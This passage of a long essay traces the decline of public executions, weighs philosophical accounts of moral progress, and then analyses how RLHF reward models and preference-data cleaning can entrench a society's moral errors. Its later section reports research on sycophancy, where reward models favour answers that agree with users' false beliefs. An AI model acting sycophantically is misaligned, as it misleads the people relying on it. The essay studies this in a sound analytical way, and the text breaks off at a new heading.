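The treaty mattered in Kyrgyzstan because a domestic court applied it. Iran ratified the main covenant in 1975, under the shah, and has never left it. Global Issues' *Afghanistan* (2024) reprints a statement in which the UN human rights office condemned three stadium executions in a week and pointed out that Afghanistan is also a party. The office regards public execution as cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, but no court in Kabul will enforce that reading of the treaty against the Taliban, who did not sign it themselves.

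Reforms can be reversed even after people have forgotten the old practice, and Iran is strong evidence of this. Most Iranians in 1979 were too young to remember Reza Shah, let alone the Qajar executioners, but that did not stop the new government from reviving public executions. Americans under 90 have no memory of a public hanging either, yet most of them opposed the livestream. Forgetting seems compatible with both reversing a reform and keeping it. It can make a practice unthinkable, but it also leaves nobody who can describe what was wrong with it.

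Support from people with independent motives better explains why some reforms lasted. In 1868 Hardy expected private hangings to deter better, Hibbert thought public ones uncivilised, and Denman hoped to end hanging altogether. If someone had later proved Hardy wrong about deterrence, the other two would have had no reason to change sides. In 2026 people objected to the American livestream for similarly varied reasons, and Hegseth would have had to answer all of them.

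Iranian reformers also had more than one motive, including a belief in regular courts and a wish to look modern to foreigners. But the people with these motives mostly depended on the same state for their influence, and one revolution removed them together. So to last, a reform needs both independent reasons and supporters with separate sources of power, as Britain had in its judges, clergymen, newspapers and opposition politicians.

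The remaining difference between the reforms that lasted and those that were reversed is whether a group that valued public punishment gained power. In September 1944, five years after France banned public executions, a firing squad in Grenoble shot six young members of a militia that had collaborated with the Germans, while thousands watched. Garland's theory would predict this, because a weak provisional government was taking over an angry country. But no French party believed that executions ought to be public, and the ban held once the emergency had passed. Iran's new rulers were just as insecure in 1979, but they also had a doctrine of visible punishment, which outlasted the insecurity.

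This explanation amounts to little more than the claim that public executions returned where people who wanted them took power. It is hard to conclude much more from so few cases, all with outcomes we already know. Still, people could have checked beforehand whether any group still rejected the reform. An observer in Tehran in 1970 could have noticed that the seminaries had never accepted it, even though the state held hardly any public executions. In London in 1900, it would have been hard to find anyone who wanted the crowds back.

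### What happened after executions moved indoors

A reform can last for a century and still delay the next one. Many American abolitionists feared that hiding executions would prolong the death penalty, while Denman thought it would hasten abolition. A simple test of these predictions is how long each place kept the death penalty for ordinary crimes in peacetime after it moved executions out of public view.

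| Place | Executions leave public view | Death penalty ends | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin | Not before abolition | 1853 | None |
| Portugal | Not before abolition | 1867 | None |
| Netherlands | Not before abolition | 1870 | None |
| Rhode Island | 1833 | 1852 | 19 |
| France | 1939 | 1981 | 42 |
| Sweden | 1877 | 1921 | 44 |
| Prussia, later West Germany | 1851 | 1949 | 98 |
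| Britain | 1868 | 1969 | 101 |
| Connecticut | 1830 | 2012 | 182 |
| Japan | 1882 | Still in force | 144 so far |

Three places went straight from public executions to none, while most of those that hid them first kept them for generations. This comparison is biased toward the Americans' view that hiding executions delays abolition, because a country that means to keep the death penalty has more reason to move executions indoors than one about to abolish it. Portugal, for example, had not executed anyone for an ordinary crime for about twenty years when it abolished the penalty. Some of the long delays therefore reflect how strongly people already supported the death penalty.

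Two American cases show that holding executions out of public view can hide the prisoner's suffering but not the weakness of the evidence. In 1851 Wisconsin hanged John McCaffary, who had drowned his wife, in front of a few thousand people, and he struggled on the rope for many minutes. The campaign against the death penalty drew on that sight, and the legislature abolished the penalty two years later. In 1845 Rhode Island hanged John Gordon, an Irish immigrant, inside a prison yard. The evidence against him was weak, and many people came to believe that he was innocent. Rhode Island abolished the death penalty seven years after his execution.

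The history of British hanging after 1868 fits this distinction. Once the crowd was gone, complaints about it stopped, and the abolitionists lost allies who had cared about little else. People paid more attention to the pain of hanging, which Parliament had ignored. In 1872 the hangman William Marwood began to use a longer drop, meant to break the prisoner's neck instead of strangling him. In 1885 a drop that was too long tore off Robert Goodale's head in Norwich prison. Reporters and the coroner publicized the accident, and the government set up a committee that worked out how far a person of each weight should fall.

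Within twenty years of the ban on public executions, officials were doing the work that Neate had requested without success. Holding executions out of public view did not prevent this change and may have helped it, because officials no longer had to manage a crowd and could treat hanging as a technical problem. But the longer drop also brought British practice closer to the quick death that Mill had assumed, which made the penalty easier to defend.

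Abolition came mainly through objections that did not depend on seeing executions. In 1950 Britain hanged Timothy Evans for murdering his baby daughter. Three years later the police discovered that John Christie, a neighbour who had testified against him, was a serial killer. This was the kind of irreversible mistake Gilpin had warned about in 1868. When Parliament suspended hanging for murder in 1965, most of the public still supported hanging, so Denman was wrong about both public opinion and the speed of the change.

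American polls also suggest that visibility has a limited effect on opinion. According to Gallup, support for the death penalty rose from 42 percent in 1966 to about 80 percent in 1994, then fell to 52 percent in October 2025. The share of Americans who thought it deterred murder fell from 62 percent in 1985 to 35 percent in 2004. Every American execution from 1966 to 2025 took place in private, so concealment can't explain why opinion moved so far in both directions, and it evidently did not stop people from changing their minds.

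Hiding executions from the public probably delayed abolition in Britain by removing the most embarrassing scenes, though by much less than the 96 years that private hangings lasted. Concealment was a step towards abolition only in that it usually came first. Saudi Arabia beheaded people in city squares for decades. In 2025 it was not among the countries known to have held public executions, but it executed at least 356 people, its highest total on record.

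How much else a government hides about executions probably matters more than whether it hides the sight of them. In October 2026, Americans learned from a court filing and recordings of emergency calls that a Tennessee execution team had repeatedly failed to get needles into the veins of a prisoner, Christa Pike. Confusion then delayed emergency help for her, according to Associated Press reports on PBS News. Lin found that Japan kept much more from its public. China classifies even the number of people it executes as a state secret, and Amnesty can say only that it believes the number is in the thousands. Chinese opponents of the death penalty can still argue that killing is wrong, but they cannot show how often courts impose the penalty, on whom, or how many of those executed were innocent.

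## How to tell a moral correction from a mere change of opinion

By 1900 hardly anyone in London wanted public hangings back, but this doesn't prove that Parliament made the right decision in 1868. Later generations usually approve of both corrections and mere drift, so we can't use their approval to tell which one occurred. A modern reader's horror at the Hamburg execution has the same weakness as evidence, because that horror is part of what changed.

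Better evidence would be a finding we would expect if people had learned something but not if only their tastes had changed. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence exists.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument attacks a belief by explaining where it came from. *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) takes the argument's standard form from the philosopher Guy Kahane. The first premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief. The second is that this process does not track the truth, which for Cofnas means that we can explain the belief completely without assuming it is true. The conclusion is that the person has no justification for the belief. For example, someone who learned that a hypnotist had planted their moral beliefs at random should stop trusting those beliefs, even though some might happen to be correct.

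Both of the main explanations of the decline of public execution in Europe invite the argument that today's widespread condemnation of public torture is no evidence that it was wrong. Foucault's account implies that people now condemn it because of an old decision about control, and Spierenburg's implies that they do so because their ancestors became squeamish. Either way, we can explain their view without supposing that public torture was ever wrong.

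Cofnas applies the argument to public execution. As governments got better at preventing violence, people saw less of it, and people grow more sensitive to things they rarely encounter. So they objected first to gruesome executions, then to public hangings and eventually, in many countries, to the death penalty itself. Cofnas also denies that empathy detects wrongs, because its benefits to our ancestors can explain why it evolved.

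The history is more complicated than this, as Amsterdam's growing use of the wheel after 1700 shows. But the debunking argument does not depend on a single cause. It would work equally well if revolution, foreign pressure or fear of crowds explained the decline, since none of them tracks moral truth either.

The argument discredits only one kind of evidence, the fact that people came to agree. It does not discredit the reasons they can give for their view. William Smith objected in 1750 that the law would do more to him than justice required, and someone convinced by that reason is not relying on how the majority changed its mind. The argument also counts against the older belief, which rulers had encouraged because they needed to frighten their subjects. If both views are discredited by their origins, we still have to compare the reasons for them.

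Cofnas's treatment of empathy is less convincing. Natural selection explains eyesight as well as empathy, and eyesight still detects real things. Empathy is a biased but useful way to detect that somebody is in pain. It cannot show that pain matters, but the Hamburg authorities already believed that pain was bad for the person who felt it, or they would not have used it as a punishment.

### Whether agreement between countries is evidence

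In the last few centuries, countries all over the world have turned against slavery, torture, conquest and the exclusion of women from voting. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) argues that debunkers cannot explain this shared pattern. Huemer is a moral realist, someone who thinks some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. Each change may have a local explanation, but he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated causes had all pushed towards equal respect for persons. He finds it simpler to suppose that people slowly recognised that this direction was correct, much as astronomers in Japan and Egypt now agree about the age of the Earth.

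In Huemer's account, most people absorb the errors of their culture, but a few are slightly less biased and recognize some of those errors. John Locke, for example, argued that Christians should tolerate other religions, but he did not extend that tolerance to atheists. Similarly, a medieval European could more easily imagine reserving the death penalty for terrible crimes than abolishing it. Reformers tend to reason better than their opponents and to have more influence, so their views spread, and the next generation of reformers starts from those views.

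Friedrich II's secret strangling order looks like one of the small steps by which a moral correction proceeds, but drift can also proceed in small steps. The English debate gives little support to the claim that reformers reason better. Gathorne Hardy relied on a colonel's impressions, and Dickens relied on a count of prisoners with no comparison group.

The coincidence is also smaller than it looks. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a blog post, compares the spread of liberal values to the spread of neckties. Important people wear ties in France, Russia, China and Nigeria, but these countries did not adopt them independently, so nobody concludes that ties are objectively correct. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) develops this reply, arguing that the liberal changes influenced one another and that societies with similar technology and economies tend to develop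 similar values. The reforms in Japan and China support this argument, since both countries changed their punishments while foreign powers were judging them.

China's much older argument about mutilation is better evidence for Huemer, because Europeans had nothing to do with it. According to the traditional histories, a young woman named Tiying petitioned Emperor Wen in 167 BC, when her father faced mutilation. She wrote that a severed limb cannot grow back, so the offender can never make a fresh start. The emperor abolished several mutilating punishments, but officials replaced some of them with floggings so severe that many people died, which shows how easily a reform made for a good reason can go wrong.

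Cofnas's main alternative to Huemer's explanation is self-interest. Most people dislike being bullied, so majorities demand better treatment when they gain power. This explains why people wanted the vote, but it doesn't explain well why they would spare murderers from torture, since murderers are few and unpopular. The debunker therefore has to explain changes in punishment mainly by changes in sensitivity and in methods of control.

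### Judging a change by how it happened

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) evaluates the process that produced a change in moral views, to try to avoid assuming that the modern view is right. If people changed their minds because they reduced their biases or tried living under different rules, we have some reason to think the new view is better.

Anderson's main example is slavery. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that powerful people make moral rules that suit them and then assume everyone accepts them. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than Northern workers, but slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south to ask for enslavement. Even opponents of slavery were biased. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted equal rights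 for women immediately but would have kept most slaves in bondage for decades. Anderson compares methods of correcting such biases to blind trials in medicine, which make a conclusion more reliable without guaranteeing it.

The gratitude of reprieved prisoners, which Mill tried to explain away in 1868, is evidence of the same kind as the slaves' escapes. But such evidence is harder to interpret for punishment than for slavery, because nearly everyone facing punishment would rather avoid it, and this alone cannot make punishment wrong. A prisoner's objection is stronger evidence when the prisoner does not contest the main penalty. Smith and Vincent Davis, for example, both expected to hang and asked only that nobody cut up their bodies.

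Anderson also values what John Stuart Mill called experiments in living. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried systems of free labour after slavery, and argues that people are more likely to correct systematic biases when everyone affected helps to interpret the results. The places that hid their executions before Britain did had in effect run such an experiment, but officials interpreted the results for Parliament, and they were unlikely to ask whether a hidden death was any easier to bear.

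Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), treats morality as a tool that people invented to live together. As Hopster summarises the theory, moral rules first helped people to cooperate and to respond better to one another's needs. Progress means that the rules do this job better, so it does not require moral facts that exist independently of people. By this measure, no longer breaking prisoners on the wheel is progress if it responds to suffering that others had ignored and causes no worse conflict, whereas moving a hanging indoors mostly benefits the neighbours rather than the prisoner.

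Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, treats social movements, from the campaign against slavery to Black Lives Matter, as a source of moral understanding as well as political pressure. This describes the campaign against lynching well, since Black Americans collected and published the evidence themselves. Condemned prisoners in eighteenth-century Europe had no such movement. They were mostly poor, did not know one another and were soon executed. The lack of a movement may help explain why Parliament discussed the crowd at length but said little about the pain of hanging.

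In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell argue that moral progress comes in several types that no single measure can capture. They distrust any account that fixes the content of morality in advance, because people are so often wrong about what morality requires. In their theory, as Cofnas describes it, human beings evolved to narrow their moral concern when outsiders seem to threaten them with disease, violence or competition, and to widen it in safer conditions. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a luxury good, which a society can lose if harsh conditions return.

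The severed heads in Ireland in the 1790s and the crowd at Grenoble in 1944 fit this prediction. The theory predicts when people will care about outsiders, not whether they should. But fear distorts judgement about many things, so a moral view that people hold only when frightened deserves less trust.

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer makes the bolder claim that social change is biased towards moral improvement. He argues that each generation inherits norms and institutions through filters that are not morally neutral, so improvements tend to survive and accumulate. Like Kitcher, Sauer thinks this can happen without objective moral facts, and he does not consider it guaranteed.

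Sauer opens with a passage from Ralph Waldo Emerson, who wrote in 1841 that juries will not convict if the criminal code is too bloody. London juries had often valued stolen goods at thirty-nine shillings to avoid a capital conviction, since stealing forty shillings' worth from a house was punishable by death. But Emerson adds that private vengeance takes over when the law is too mild. Kentucky's legislators brought back local hanging for rape in 1920 for a similar reason. A mechanism that adjusts the law to what people will tolerate improves it only if they already tolerate the right things. Sauer also lists mechanisms without this weakness, including new knowledge and experiments in living.

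These philosophers use "progress" in different senses. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) distinguishes narrow moral progress, which involves a change in moral attitudes, from wide moral progress, which includes any morally welcome change, such as a fall in child mortality. The end of public hanging could be progress in the wide sense even if nobody in Parliament had learned anything about right and wrong. To find out whether anyone had, we have to look at the reasons for ending it.

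### Five tests

The accounts above suggest five questions to ask about a practice that a society has given up:

- Did its defenders rely on a factual claim that was false, or that nobody had checked?
- Did it conflict with principles that the same society already held?
- Did the people who judged it ignore those who suffered it?
- Did its defenders have an interest in keeping it?
- Would people on all sides reject it if they knew the facts?

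Answering yes to any of these questions is some evidence that giving up the practice was a moral correction. The table applies them separately to the torment, the display and the killing.

| Test | Torment before death | Public display of the killing and the corpse | The killing itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False or unchecked factual claim | Yes: real pain deters a crowd no better than convincing pretence | Yes: nobody had measured whether watching deterred people | Disputed: people still disagree about deterrence |
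| Conflict with accepted principles | Yes, where the law claimed to avoid needless cruelty | Partly: clergy offered forgiveness, but courts denied a grave | Mostly no, apart from the risk of killing the innocent |
| Those affected ignored | Yes | Yes, but concealment also shuts out the public | Partly: prisoners had little say, but murder victims have none |
| Bias from interest | Yes, especially among insecure rulers and slaveholders | Yes, but many critics had interests too | Some on both sides |
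| Rejection by all sides once informed | Nearly | Widespread, but not complete | No |

The case against torment is the strongest and does not depend on modern statistics. If Friedrich's secret strangling still frightened the crowd, the pain did nothing to deter crime. Anyone in Hamburg in 1616 who defended the wheel as a deterrent could have worked this out. The English also broke their own principle against lingering deaths when they punished the rebels in Antigua.

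The tests give conflicting results for public display. Exposing a corpse punished relatives who had done nothing, and the courts ignored their petitions for burial. But if ignoring those affected is an error, moving executions behind a wall could make it worse, as Serjeant Gaselee feared in 1868. The test for interest is also hard to apply, because the townspeople who wanted the gallows gone also wanted quieter streets.

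The test of informed agreement, which requires people who support a practice to learn the facts and then reject it, is the easiest to misuse. Almost nobody defends breaking on the wheel today, but drift could have produced that agreement. Justice Thurgood Marshall proposed a similar test in *Furman v. Georgia*, the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down the existing death penalty laws. He thought that Americans who knew how the death penalty worked would reject it, unless they wanted retribution for its own sake. In a 1976 study, Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar gave residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, information about the penalty. Support fell, but people who wanted retribution were less likely to change their minds.

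### The sincere retributivist

Imagine a Hamburg magistrate who believes that the carpenter deserves to suffer for killing the child, whatever effect this has on crime. He makes no claim about deterrence, so no study can prove him wrong. His city already accepts the principle of an eye for an eye. He gains nothing from the execution, he has listened to the carpenter's plea, and he sincerely says that he would deserve the same for the same crime. He fails only the last test, because many informed people would disagree with him. But he could reply that they are mistaken.

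The tests cannot refute this man, but they can show that the remaining disagreement is about what people deserve rather than facts or fairness. They also show how unusual he is, since real authorities such as the Strasbourg council relied heavily on deterrence.

Even the magistrate's own principle does not clearly support the wheel. Breaking a man's limbs one at a time is more than repayment in kind for a killing with a hatchet. The magistrate could answer that killing a child is worse than killing a man, but then he would need some way to decide how much extra pain the worse crime deserves.

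Immanuel Kant, the most famous retributivist, insisted in 1797 that murderers must be executed, but without any mistreatment that would degrade their humanity. He gave quartering as an example of a punishment that dishonours humanity itself. So a retributivist can agree that ending torment in executions was a correction and still think that abolishing the death penalty was an error.

### What relativists can say

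A relativist could object that these tests are themselves local customs. Wilson's *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?* attributes to the philosopher Jesse Prinz the view that moral beliefs are simply facts about a tribe. On this view, we differ from people who accepted slavery as we differ from Victorian ladies who wore whalebone corsets. We may prefer our own ways, but nobody discovered that slavery was wrong. Asking whether a society listened to the people it punished would then only measure how much it resembled ours, since a magistrate in 1616 would have seen no reason to care what a child's murderer thought of being broken on the wheel.

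This is a good objection to the test about ignoring those affected, but a much weaker one to the tests for false facts and conflicting principles, because the magistrate appealed to facts and principles himself. If he defended the wheel as a deterrent and the pain deterred nobody, he was mistaken by his own standards. Removing such a mistake is a correction even if there are no moral truths beyond what societies accept, so a relativist can accept it too. But this gives the relativist no grounds to criticize a society whose cruelty is consistent and well informed.

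Wilson thinks that slavery in the ancient world must have been wrong, because otherwise we have learned nothing about it since, which seems to her plainly false. This is too quick, because we would also think we had learned something if our values had merely drifted. Her more useful suggestion is to ask how people learned that slavery was wrong, and what arguments, protests and novels contributed. She accepts that some differences involve no learning, such as whether families or care homes should look after the old. When executions stopped tormenting the condemned, people could have learned that the pain served no purpose the public could see. It is harder to say what Britain learned about killing murderers when it stopped doing so, apart from how often its courts made mistakes.

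### What defenders of the death penalty can say

Lerner (2024), in *The Puzzling Persistence of Capital Punishment*, argues against the idea that history is on the abolitionists' side. Western intellectuals have called the death penalty a relic for more than 250 years, and the public has repeatedly disappointed them. Ten American states abolished it between 1897 and 1917, and eight of them brought it back within a few decades. About three-quarters of the states passed new death penalty laws within four years of *Furman*. In West Germany, political and legal elites abolished the penalty in 1949 without much public support. Lerner attributes the penalty's persistence to a desire for retribution that he considers part of human nature. He also points out that Kant, Adam Smith, Hegel and Mill defended it.

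Lerner is right that the trend proves little, but the persistence of the penalty proves little too. If natural selection gave people a desire for revenge, Cofnas's debunking argument applies to that desire as much as to empathy. People have also long tended to favour their own group, and Lerner would presumably not accept that as an argument for doing so in court.

A better argument for the death penalty uses the same tests. The person a murder affects most cannot testify, so a debate that consults prisoners but not their victims is also biased. Educated abolitionists may find mercy easier because they are less likely to be murdered. An abolitionist can answer that relatives of murder victims disagree about the penalty and nobody can know what the dead would have wanted. But neither point is a reason to think the victims would have sided with the prisoner.

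On the evidence here, ending torment was a correction, and ending public display was probably one too, though the way governments did it had drawbacks. Whether abolishing the death penalty corrects an error depends on what murderers deserve and how many wrongful executions a society may risk. The tests do not settle either question.

### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

All five tests concern practices that somebody has already questioned. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that we are probably also committing serious wrongs that we have not recognised. He calls a serious wrong a moral catastrophe if it affects people on a very large scale and many members of society share responsibility for it. Slavery would meet this definition, but public executions in a city like Chester were too few to qualify.

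His first argument is inductive. Almost every known society has done terrible things while thinking well of itself. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Like them, we can see how far our values have improved but not how far they still have to go, and we would be surprisingly lucky to be the first generation that got everything right.

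This argument works only if the earlier societies were really wrong, and Williams openly assumes moral realism. If moral opinions had merely drifted, every past society would also look bad to the people who came later. Someone who doubts moral realism could still make a narrower induction, using only past practices that rested on false factual beliefs or broke the society's own principles, and there are enough of these to be worrying.

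His second argument is disjunctive because it combines many separate ways of going wrong. We might be mistaken about animals, abortion, foreign poverty, war or what we owe to future generations. Suppose we are 95 percent sure that we are not making a catastrophic mistake on each of fifteen independent issues. The chance that we are right about all of them is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 percent, so we are more likely than not to be wrong about at least one.

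The chance of a catastrophe depends on how the possible errors are related. If they all had a single cause, so that we were wrong about everything or nothing, the chance would be only 5 percent, though the catastrophe would be much bigger. If no two errors could occur together, it would be 75 percent. Williams considers his figure conservative, partly because some of the possible errors exclude each other. In one of his examples, we may be punishing criminals more harshly than they deserve, or more leniently than their victims deserve. He calculates that the United States holds at least one and a half million prisoners who would be free if it imprisoned people at the rate of Britain, Canada or Mexico.

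Being more careful about each issue does not solve this problem, because caution in one direction can be a mistake in the other. Williams instead wants societies to look harder for their errors and to stay able to correct them. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861. If enough states had ratified it, it would have permanently stopped the federal government from abolishing slavery.

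By the same reasoning, Williams should be uneasy about a treaty that forbids a country ever to restore the death penalty, such as the one that binds Kyrgyzstan. But wrongly abolishing the penalty is easier to undo than wrongly keeping it. A country that was wrong to abolish it can change its law and execute later murderers, although abolition may have done harm in the meantime. No later decision can reverse an execution, and when Britain pardoned Timothy Evans in 1966, it had hanged him sixteen years earlier.

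## How a value-learning system takes in a moral error and why it fails to notice

If Williams is right that every society probably commits serious wrongs it has not recognised, then the people who supply an AI system's training data probably do too. Their opinions can enter a language model through text prediction, preference data and written principles.

### Text, comparisons and principles

*LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) describes how a language model learns to predict text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the actual next word, then adjusts the model to make its error slightly smaller. After a vast number of repetitions, the model contains clusters of associations that work as concepts. A model trained on English newspapers of the 1840s would learn that reports of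 hangings describe the crowd and the prisoner's repentance. Training would reward it for working out whether a hanging was right only if that helped it predict the next word.

Values a language model learns from text can survive later training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers often build one by further training an existing language model. The study found that reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, differed systematically in their values. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the preference data. So the scores reflect the text the language model first learned from as well as the raters' opinions.

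Preference data usually enters a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides this process into three stages. Developers first train the language model on good example answers. They then train a reward model to predict which answers raters will choose. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

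Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, see some promise in methods that replace human ratings with explicit rules or with supervision by another model. But explicit rules may not avoid the raters' mistakes, because people still have to write the rules and a model interprets them using concepts it learned from text. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 prohibited "cruel and unusual punishments", yet English courts went on sentencing women to burn for another century. A model trained on the legal texts of that period would learn that the rule and the burnings were compatible.

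### A thousand judgements on public hanging

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent. If we already know the share of people who prefer A, p, we can turn the formula round to find the gap between the scores:

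r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 1,000 people in a past society each compare two answers about how to punish a murderer. Answer A recommends a public hanging and answer B opposes it. If 900 people choose A, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples of this size, is 1/√(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.105. The table shows what happens if the developers collect more judgements from the same society and 90 percent of people still choose A.

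| Judgements | Score gap | Standard error | 95% range for the share in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.105 | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 0.033 | 89.4% to 90.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.2 | 0.0105 | 89.8% to 90.2% |

A hundred times more data makes the estimate of what these people prefer ten times more precise but does not systematically change it. The estimate is excellent for that purpose, but developers make a mistake when they also use it as an estimate of what is right, because the calculation does not distinguish between the two. If public hanging was a moral error, more data increases the system's confidence in that error.

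The last stage of training can also exaggerate the majority's view. In the idealised version that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, then with λ at 1 it would end up recommending public hanging nine times out of ten, like the raters. With λ at 0.5, the odds would be 81 to 1, so the model would recommend it almost 99 percent of the time, although one person in ten had objected. Real training only approximates this calculation.

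*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the Bradley–Terry formula as a claim that human values really are single numbers. The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes none of them. The scores therefore also cannot show that both answers in a pair are bad. If Prussian officials in 1749 had compared breaking a strangled man on the wheel with breaking a conscious one, they might well have preferred to strangle him first. The data would have recorded that preference, but no objection to the wheel.

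### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Random errors differ from one judge to another, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. If each rater in the example had a one in ten chance of doing this, the recorded share in favour of public hanging would fall from 90 to 82 percent and the gap would shrink from 2.2 to about 1.5, but the majority's answer would still win. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested much heavier noise, which changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels. The predicted mathematical trend still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that it takes more samples for the noise to average out fully.

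A systematic error does not average out, because most judges share it. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula, a condition that affects a fraction f of the judgements and shifts each one's probability by δ moves the overall share by f × δ. If f is 20 percent and δ is 15 percentage points, the share moves by three points, whether there are a thousand judgements or a million.

Their own concern is that raters under strain, for example from reading distressing material, may come to favour soothing answers. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the effect in a real system. A society's moral error could be much worse, because f may be close to 100 percent when nearly everyone grew up with the same practice.

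People who live under the same conditions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of judgements by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group of similar people and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand judgements provide only as much evidence as about 48 independent ones. In the hanging example, this would raise the standard error from 0.105 to about 0.48 and widen the range for the share in favour to 78–96 percent.

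If everyone heard the same sermons and read the same newspapers, it may be fairer to treat the whole society as one group. With the same correlation of 0.1, any number of judgements would then be worth at most about ten independent ones. That correlation is only an illustration, but the calculation shows how little 100,000 people with the same upbringing might add to the first few dozen. A developer who made this correction would be much less confident that the result applied to anyone outside that society, though the best estimate of the gap would still be 2.2.

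There is good evidence that present-day preference data has a systematic bias towards sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues proved that a reward model can learn raters' systematic bias towards agreement even from unlimited data. They then tested public reward models on factual questions that included a user's false belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

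The researchers conclude that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves rather than from a failure to model them. They could detect the sycophancy because their questions had known answers, but there is no comparable answer key for the morality of public hanging.

Failure to notice a bias also limits the methods for removing it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) deals with reward models that learn superficial cues that predict the preferred answer in the training data. Its method estimates how each training pair affects performance on a set of test questions, then reweights the pairs. Someone must choose the target, so developers could use the method to reduce a moral error only after they had recognised it.

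### Deleting the dissenters

The 100 people who opposed public hanging are the only sign in the data that something might be wrong, but their answers also look like labelling mistakes. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 methods for cleaning preference data. One method trains eight reward models on the dataset being cleaned and averages their scores. For each pair, it subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score. It then treats the 10 to 40 percent of pairs with the lowest results as mislabelled.

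In the hanging example, each of the 900 judgements in favour gets a result of about +2.2, and each of the 100 against gets about −2.2. If the developers remove the lowest 10 percent, they delete all 100 judgements against. The remaining 900 are unanimous, so the Bradley–Terry formula has no finite solution, and training would keep pushing the scores apart until something else stopped it. Removing only 50 of the judgements against would double the odds from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1. In a larger dataset on many subjects, other unusual judgements might be deleted first, but the judgements against hanging would still be likely candidates because they contradict such a strong pattern.

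Cleaning the data has benefits. Yeh and Li examined 50 pairs that one method had marked as unreliable and found that many came from poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Removing suspect pairs generally produced better models than reversing their labels. But Yeh and Li acknowledge that nobody has a ground truth for preference data, so they could not calculate how many sound judgements each method wrongly removed.

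The most consistently effective method in their tests uses a committee of six existing reward models and removes a pair if more than half of them disagree with the label. Its effect on the hanging data would depend on what the models were trained on. Models trained on the same society would vote to remove the 100 dissenters, while present-day models would probably vote to remove the 900 supporters. Most modern readers would prefer the second result, but it would come from the committee's earlier training, not from the historical data.

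Some developers set out to reduce the influence of minority preferences. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) proposes a method for training image generators that is meant to correct the "negative influence of minority preferences", though it notes that minority labels include genuine differences of taste as well as mistakes. Following the majority may be sensible for a company that wants most people to like its pictures, but the same method applied to moral judgements would weaken the evidence that the majority is wrong.

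Other researchers try to separate the two kinds of disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and "signal" when it comes from people's beliefs and experiences. One clue is whether the disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their disagreement persisted, so noise alone could not explain it.

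Another clue is who disagrees. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove noise but keep systematic disagreements. On synthetic data, it recovered the true answers better than traditional methods. It might keep the 100 dissenters' judgments if most were Quakers, because their shared opposition to hanging would form a visible pattern. It would have more difficulty if they were scattered individuals who had each come to doubt the practice alone.

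The data may not even show that there are 100 settled dissenters. Every person might favour public hanging nine times out of ten, depending on mood, and the totals would be the same. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot identify hidden types of raters, and that developers need rankings of three or more. Developers could also ask the same people again if the records identified them, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that raters cannot be reliably identified.

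### Two magistrates who make the same choice

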